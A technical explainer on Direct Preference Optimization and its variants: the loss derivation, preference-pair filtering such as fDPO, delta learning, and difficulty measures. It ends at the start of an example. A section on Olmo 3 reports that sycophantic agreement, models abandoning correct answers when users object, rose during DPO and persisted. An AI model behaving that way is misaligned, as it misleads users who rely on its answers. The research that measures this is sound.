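# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization: filtering, balancing, token-level credit and self-generated pairs

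## What DPO does with a preference pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one preferred and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Until then, RLHF had required a separate model to score responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise those scores.

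DPO has many variants. Some filter the preference pairs or generate new ones with the model being trained. Others change the loss to give more weight to one response than the other, or to particular tokens. Nearly all start from the same few equations, so someone who knows what plain DPO does with a single pair can usually tell what a variant changes.

### Imitation and comparison

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a distribution over actions.

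Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model by imitation, usually comes before DPO. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. One limitation, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, is that the model learns only from correct responses and never from ones marked as bad.

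Preference pairs carry that information and are often cheaper to collect, since a person can compare two answers without being able to write an expert one. In most current datasets, a strong language model does the comparing, according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF.

An experiment in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that responses can be useful in preference pairs even when training a model to imitate them makes it worse. The developers had a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on responses from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. They then built preference pairs with responses from Qwen3 32B as the preferred side and responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected side. DPO on those pairs raised the average to 72.9.

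### The Bradley-Terry model and the penalised objective

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

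$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

The assumption of a single reward function is strong because it leaves no room for annotators who want different things. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that training under this assumption tends to skew a model towards the majority's preferences.

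RLHF in its classic form fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference can get high scores that are unreliable. Second, without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

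The standard algorithm for this objective was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO must sample new responses throughout training and, according to Xiao and colleagues, hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward.

### Deriving the loss

DPO reaches the same objective by solving it on paper. The derivation has four steps.

The penalty is itself an average over the policy's responses, so it can go inside the expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

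$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but summed over all responses it does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The correction leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, and so has no influence on which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

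$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a difference in reward changes the probabilities. If two responses differ in reward by 0.161, their relative odds change by a factor of 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 1.17 when $\beta$ is 1.

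The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. The second step is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The resulting preference probability depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under two models, which a computer can evaluate.

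Finally, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and choose its parameters to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

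The log-ratio of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in the pair, and the loss depends only on this margin.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which rewards the method can represent, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every such family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the log-ratio form. The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, so its guarantee does not extend to a real network trained on a finite set of pairs.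 Many of the variants respond to problems that arise under those conditions.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows what a training step does. Write $u$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and since the reference model is frozen, only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

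The bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with equal coefficients. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's gradient. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference and all margins are zero. As a pair's margin grows, its weight shrinks towards 0, and if training on other pairs drives the margin negative, the weight rises above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

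A pair's weight depends only on the policy's current margin. The loss treats a pair with one excellent answer and one dangerous answer the same way as a pair that an annotator ranked almost at random. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert cites this equal treatment as a motive for several of the variants.

### A worked pair

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.05. After some training, the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02.

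| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy probability | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Log-ratio | log 2 = 0.693 | log 0.4 = −0.916 |
| Implicit reward | 0.069 | −0.092 |

The margin is 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.916) = 0.161. The loss is −log σ(0.161) = 0.616, down from 0.693 at the start of training, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.161) = 0.460, down from 0.5. The weight has fallen by only 8%, even though the preferred response has gone from being as likely as the rejected one to being five times as likely.

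The cause is the small $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the same probabilities would have given a margin of 1.609, a loss of 0.182 and a weight of 0.167, and the pair would have had little further effect on training. The loss contains no explicit penalty, but a larger $\beta$ still restrains the policy because the weight shrinks after a smaller change in the policy.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches about 2.2, which requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of roughly 3.5 billion. A shift this large is plausible because real responses have very small probabilities. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is why software stores the logarithm, here −139. For two answers of that length, the odds would shift by this factor if each token of the preferred answer became about 6%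 more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less probable.

The example also shows how little the loss constrains the policy. The two responses account for 0.10 of the reference model's probability and 0.12 of the policy's. The loss has no term for the policy's remaining 0.88, which covers all other responses. It also doesn't fix the level of the two probabilities. A policy that gave them 0.01 and 0.002 would have the same margin and loss. Such a fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

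### What the first experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the most controlled task, models continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO gave the highest reward at every distance, even compared with a PPO run with direct access to the classifier.

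GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's summaries at its best setting. Human raters chose DPO over PPO 58% of the time in a direct comparison. The evidence is thinner for dialogue, because a publicly available PPO model failed to beat Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model from which DPO training had started. The paper therefore used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO.

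These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later work has been less favourable to DPO. Lambert cites several comparisons, some on controlled data, in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better. He suggests that DPO suffers from training on responses from other models or from earlier versions of the same model.

DPO saves compute and memory. It generates no text during training, and because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory. The defaults in the original paper were $\beta = 0.1$ (0.5 for summarisation), batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. That learning rate is very low, and the field took some months to find settings like it. By Lambert's account, DPO only caught on in the autumn of 2023, about half a year after the paper.

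### Where a variant can intervene

The log of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a log-ratio is one too. Writing $\ell_t(y)$ for the contribution of token $t$, a more general loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in S} f\!\left(\beta\Big[\,a_w\sum_t c_t\,\ell_t(y_w) \;-\; a_l\sum_t c_t\,\ell_t(y_l)\Big]\right)$$

Plain DPO uses every available pair, sets $f(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ and sets all the coefficients to 1 (averaging over the pairs instead of summing only rescales the loss). Most variants change one or two of the following:

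- The choice of pairs, $S$. A developer can drop pairs whose label is doubtful or whose responses teach little, or can present the pairs in a particular order.
- The source of the responses. In the original outline both come from the reference model before training begins. They can also come from stronger or weaker models, or from the policy itself as it changes.
- The form of the loss, $f$, and of the quantity inside it. Variants demand a minimum margin, replace the logarithm with a squared error, divide by response length or do without the reference model.
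- The weights on the two responses, $a_w$ and $a_l$. Unequal values push harder on one side of the pair.
- The weights on tokens, $c_t$. Plain DPO credits or blames every token of a response alike, including those that had nothing to do with the preference.

Liu and colleagues also classify the literature by reference to parts of the loss, using four categories: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Lambert warns that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. If that is right, researchers who propose a new loss have to show that it improves results with both held fixed.

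### The usual benchmarks

Papers on DPO variants tend to report results on the same few tests:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the usual headline figure is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical correction for answer length.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users, and again a judge model compares the answers with those of a fixed baseline.
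- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which a judge model grades from 1 to 10.
- IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, scored on the final number. Current models solve nearly all of it, and in this literature it mostly serves to check that preference training has not damaged reasoning.

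The correction for length matters because judge models favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that, with a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking it about conciseness as well brought its win rates closer to the human ones. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, compared with 65% agreement between two humans.

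### DPO beside reinforcement learning today

In 2023, DPO was a replacement for reinforcement learning. Recent open pipelines more often use it between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks answers to mathematics, coding or formatting tasks, and the result serves as the reward.

*Olmo 3* directly tests this order at 7 billion parameters. SFT alone averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the 0.8-point gap between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning means little. The 2.2-point gain from doing DPO before reinforcement learning, compared with reinforcement learning without DPO, is better evidence.

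In *Thomson*, a report on a large model that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen weights, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of DPO as a warm start for reinforcement learning. They were concerned that DPO might improve the average answer while narrowing the range of answers that reinforcement learning could later explore, so they measured the best reward among $k$ sampled answers on held-out tasks. The DPO model beat its starting point at every $k$ they tried.

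The DPO stage is optional. The developers of Mellum 2 skip it and run reinforcement learning directly on their SFT models because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data has an answer that a program can check, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). DPO can also have effects that later training does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

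## Filtering pairs by the quality of the responses

A preference label records only which of two responses is better. Both may be poor, and DPO will still train the model to favor the preferred one. Anyone filtering the data therefore has to decide whether a poor preferred response does more harm than a poor rejected one.

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the quality of the rejected one. If the rejected response is good, DPO makes it less likely, but a language model can usually give many other good responses to the same prompt. A poor preferred response does more harm because DPO makes it more likely, and since probabilities sum to 1, this lowers the probability of better responses.

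Morimura and colleagues also calculate how a small training step affects the two responses in a pair. The step changes a response's probability by roughly that probability times the change in its logarithm. If the gradients of the two log-probabilities have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the step raises the preferred response's log-probability about as much as it lowers the rejected one's, so the more probable response changes more in absolute terms. For example, if the preferred response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, a change of 0.01 in each log-probability raises the first probability by about 0.001 and lowers the second by about 0.0002. They checked these two assumptions about the gradients on 120 pairs of responses to a single prompt and found that they roughly held.

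The calculation is weaker than it looks because it leaves out how the step affects similar responses. That effect is the important one, since real responses are so improbable that neither change matters in itself. The case for filtering the preferred side rests mainly on experiments.

### Filtered DPO

Filtered DPO (fDPO) removes pairs whose preferred response is worse than what the policy can already write. It begins with an SFT model and a reward model, which the developer trains on the same preference pairs that DPO will use. Each epoch then has three steps:

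1. Sample one response from the current policy for every remaining prompt.
2. Score that response and the pair's preferred response with the reward model. If the new response scores higher, delete the pair for good.
3. Train with the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs that remain.

The sampled responses serve only as a yardstick and never enter the training data.

For example, a prompt about removing a wine stain might have a preferred response that scores 1.2 and a rejected one that scores 0.3. In the first epoch, the policy's own answer scores 0.9, so the filter keeps the pair. By the fourth epoch, the policy has improved and its answer scores 1.5, so the filter drops the pair. The filter doesn't use the rejected response's score, so it would have dropped the pair even if that score were −5.

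Testing each pair against a single sample is noisy, but repeating the test every epoch makes the filter strict. Suppose the reward model is accurate and the policy does not improve. A preferred response better than 90% of the policy's answers then has a 10% chance of removal at each epoch and a 43% chance of surviving eight epochs. A response at the median has a 0.4% chance of surviving that long. Morimura and colleagues observed that the number of remaining pairs fell roughly exponentially.

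### Experiments with fDPO

The experiments used Pythia models, an open family of small language models. In place of human annotators, a public reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the trained models.

The first experiments used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing preference methods. For half the pairs, the SFT model generated two responses, and the better one was preferred. For the other half, the best-of-16 pairs, it generated 16 responses; the best was preferred and a random one of the rest was rejected. At 160 million parameters, plain DPO did worse on this mixture than on best-of-16 pairs alone, while PPO did about equally well on both. At 1.4 billion parameters, fDPO on the mixture matched plain DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone.

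A second set of experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and the Anthropic HH dataset, which has separate collections of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A quarter of the pairs kept their original responses, and the SFT model wrote the responses for the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's. Morimura and colleagues also ran a version with half original and half generated responses. The table gives the average win rate over three seeds.

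| Collection | Original responses | DPO | fDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 0.543 | 0.628 |
| Harmless | 25% | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| Helpful | 50% | 0.575 | 0.602 |
| Harmless | 50% | 0.856 | 0.955 |

These win rates are better evidence than the reward scores because GPT-4o was not used to label the data. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts from each collection, two people preferred fDPO's answer to DPO's in 66% of judgements on the helpful prompts and 60% on the harmless ones. With so few prompts, the 60% figure could easily be due to chance.

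The filter worked best with no safety margin, dropping a pair whenever the policy's response won by any amount. Larger margins made the filter more accurate about the pairs it dropped, but it missed more of the poor ones, and the final model was worse. Smaller reward models also did better when Morimura and colleagues tried sizes of 14M, 70M and 160M parameters with a 160M policy. They have no explanation for this result, which conflicts with earlier work on reward models and comes from a single policy size.

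fDPO could run for up to twice as many epochs as DPO. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because the shrinking data set left fDPO with fewer training steps in total and a similar running time. The larger limitations are the size of the models and the lack of any baseline except plain DPO. A developer could also filter the pairs once, before training, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain that would capture.

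### The case that the preferred response dominates

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study the same question with a larger model and some theory. Fix a prompt and let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the data. Assume that the data set draws the two sides of each pair independently. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, pairs with $a$ preferred occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ preferred occur with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the share with $a$ preferred is

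$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

DPO models this share as $\sigma$ of the difference between the two implicit rewards, and its loss is lowest when the two sides agree. The implicit reward must therefore equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

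The result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If a response makes up 2% of the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones, its ratio is 2. Before rescaling, DPO doubles its probability when $\beta$ is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Pan and colleagues conclude that when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the best DPO can do is imitate the preferred responses. They also conclude that two sets of rejected responses lead to similar policies if they differ only in regions where preferred responses are rare.

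Both conclusions are narrower than the claim that the preferred side dominates. The formula is symmetric in the two sides, since halving $\pi_l$ for a response has the same effect as doubling $\pi_w$. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is raised to the tenth power, so the optimum can lie far beyond the typical preferred response.

A related theorem covers training in which the preferred responses stay fixed while the current policy generates new rejected ones. Because the average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero, for small $\beta$ the rejected responses contribute almost nothing except a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and DPO behaves much like SFT on the preferred responses. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, a large public set of prompts with responses from many models, this version of DPO had a length-controlled win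 rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT.

The main experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one side of the pair at a time. Length-controlled win rates, averaged over three runs, were as follows (the starting model scored 12.7%):

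| Response that varies | Its average reward score | As rejected, against the best | As preferred, against the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.93 | – | 36.5 |
| High | −3.22 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | −4.18 | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | −4.90 | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | −8.54 | 36.5 | – |

Changing the rejected response from high to worst lowered its score by 5.3 points and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. Changing the preferred response from low to best raised its score by 4.0 points and the win rate by 10.7 points. The second comparison is flawed because a better preferred response also widens the gap to the rejected one.

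Pan and colleagues also separated the effect of better preferred responses from the effect of a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. Better preferred responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was held near 3.5 points, and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was held near 1.4. They then kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 percentage points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. These results suggest that improving the preferred responses helps more than using worse rejected ones.

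### Delta learning

By contrast, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model even when both are weak. Under this hypothesis, the preferred responses can be no better than the model's own, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. They expect SFT on the same preferred responses to either not help the model or make it worse.

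Their simplest experiment used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the number of headings in the model's responses towards the number in its training examples. DPO followed the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and increased the number far beyond anything in the data, until the model was turning almost every word into a heading.

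The same approach worked on ordinary tasks. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Its developers had built their preference data by sampling strong models and having GPT-4o score the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. DPO on those data raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as the starting model, and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs gave an average of 63.4, without any model judging the responses. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave 62.9.

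To explain why this can work, Geng and colleagues analyse a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Two teachers label each example, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel, so the student learns only from disagreements. If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and err independently, the stronger one is right in 61% of disagreements. A student that is already right 80% of the time is more accurate than these labels, yet training on them can still improve it.

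More exactly, represent the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher by vectors $\theta_0$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ of length 1. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be their cosine similarities to the true classifier, and let $P$ remove the component of a vector along the true one. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\big\langle P\theta_0,\;P(\theta_c-\theta_r)\big\rangle \;>\;0$$

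The first term is the useful signal, and it grows with the gap between the teachers. The second measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually small. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers improve the student. The proof assumes random errors, but language models tend to make similar ones.

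Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extend the idea to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training it to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's improved its mathematics about as much as training it on DeepSeek-R1 solutions that a verifier had sorted into right and wrong. Whether the final answers were correct mattered little. The researchers built four data sets from one 4B model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers among the preferred and rejected solutions. All four raised average mathematics accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. The usual practice of preferring correct answers to incorrect ones did best, but the differences are small. The gain from reversed labels suggests that part of the improvement came from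 something other than the correctness of the answers.

### Fixed pairs of models and the Olmo 3 data

*Olmo 3* applies delta learning by pairing a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a deliberately poor one from Qwen3 0.6B, which widens the gap in quality. The data for the 7B Instruct model included 125,000 of these pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose both responses from the output of 23 models, and a further 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

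Using the same two models throughout has a drawback. Any consistent difference between them predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong the clue is. If the preferred model shows some feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a fraction $p_r$, the feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

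$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, checking for bullet points gives the right label 70% of the time. More data from the same two models will not make bullet points less predictive of the label.

In the data from fixed pairs of models, Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. In a data set built from many models and a judge, the preferred response was longer in only 55% of pairs. DPO on the judged data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while DPO on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Yet training on fixed pairs produced larger margins, and the policy ranked more of the training pairs correctly. Good training metrics with flat benchmark scores are a reason to suspect that the policy has learned a shortcut, such as favoring longer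 responses. A developer can check for this risk before training by measuring how well length and formatting alone predict the label.

Curci and colleagues also tested a method without a judge, drawing responses from nine models ranked roughly by benchmark scores. This improved the average result over fixed pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the judged data remained clearly better. Variety therefore accounts for at most part of the difference. Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using a single pair of models. The two groups used different generators, prompts and starting models, and no experiment yet shows which of these matters.

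The Olmo 3 data show that a fixed pair of generating models can also transfer behaviour that is hard to see in any single response. The study of sycophancy measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs gave 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Yet the preferred responses in the data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones, and removing up to 60,000 of the pairs most associated with the behaviour did not reduce it. A filter that scores responses one at a time is unlikely to remove a difference spread across the whole data set. Choosing the generating models differently is more promising, since training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half the increase.

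### When both findings can hold

Pan et al. and Geng et al. trained the same starting model, so their disagreement must come from the data or the measurements. Three conditions explain much of it.

Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Improving the preferred responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's, and then made little further difference. When the preferred responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the starting model, the gain was smaller than predicted from the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. Many UltraFeedback responses come from older and weaker models, so the lower tiers in Pan and colleagues' experiments are probably low enough that better preferred responses would still help. This is an inference, since the two groups scored quality on different scales.

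The gap also has to be large enough. In the 21 data sets, results improved with the gap up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have found only a small effect from widening the gap because most of their pairs already had a large enough one. Their weakest combination, low over worst, still doubled the starting model's win rate, as delta learning would predict. But a gap is not always enough. Training the policy to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than the policy's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

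The results also depend on the benchmark. When Pan and colleagues held the gap near 3.5, better preferred responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues base their main claim on an average over 11 benchmarks, in which AlpacaEval 2 counts for one eleventh.

These conditions also matter for fDPO. In its AlpacaFarm experiments at 1.4 billion parameters, the better pairs had an average gap of 2.2 on the labelling model's scale, and the poorer pairs had an average gap of 1.2. By removing poor preferred responses, the filter may also have removed pairs with small gaps, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The Anthropic HH results separate them more convincingly, because the original and generated pairs had similar gaps.

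fDPO suits data of mixed quality in which many preferred responses are worse than the policy's own. It's a poor match for delta learning. Qwen 2.5 3B and Tülu-3-8B-SFT are about equally capable, so the filter might delete around half of the pairs in the first epoch, although training on all of them worked well. For such data, a filter on the gap makes more sense. Lee and colleagues had a judge score 16,500 pairs on several aspects of reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on all of them.

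## Filtering or ordering pairs by difficulty

A correctly labelled pair with a good preferred response and a clearly worse rejected one can still be of no use to a particular model. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of two long numbers, and only the preferred answer is correct. A model that can't add numbers of that length can't tell which answer is correct. DPO will still lower the loss on the pair, perhaps by making the model memorise the digits or favour shorter answers. At the other extreme, a model that has already learned the distinction from other pairs has a large margin on this one, so the pair's gradient is close to zero.

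fDPO takes the model into account by comparing the preferred response with the policy's own output. Difficulty measures concern the comparison instead, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some drop the difficult pairs, some train on nothing else, and some keep them but change the loss. Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "difficult" for different things.

### Ways to measure difficulty

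Five measures are in common use:

- The reward gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, according to a reward model or a judge. It doesn't depend on the policy.
- The implicit-reward margin is the margin from the DPO loss, which a developer can compute with the policy or with any other DPO-trained model.
- The validation loss of a pair is its DPO loss under models that trained on other pairs.
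- The influence of a pair is the amount by which a training step on it lowers the loss on a validation set.
- The distance between the responses is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, or the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

Validation loss depends only on the margin, so the two rank pairs identically when the same model computes both. In practice, they differ in which model scores the pairs. A model that trained on a pair may have a large margin on it because it memorised the pair, whereas a model that never saw the pair has a large margin only if what it learned from other pairs generalises.

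The reward gap can give quite a different ranking, as four invented pairs show:

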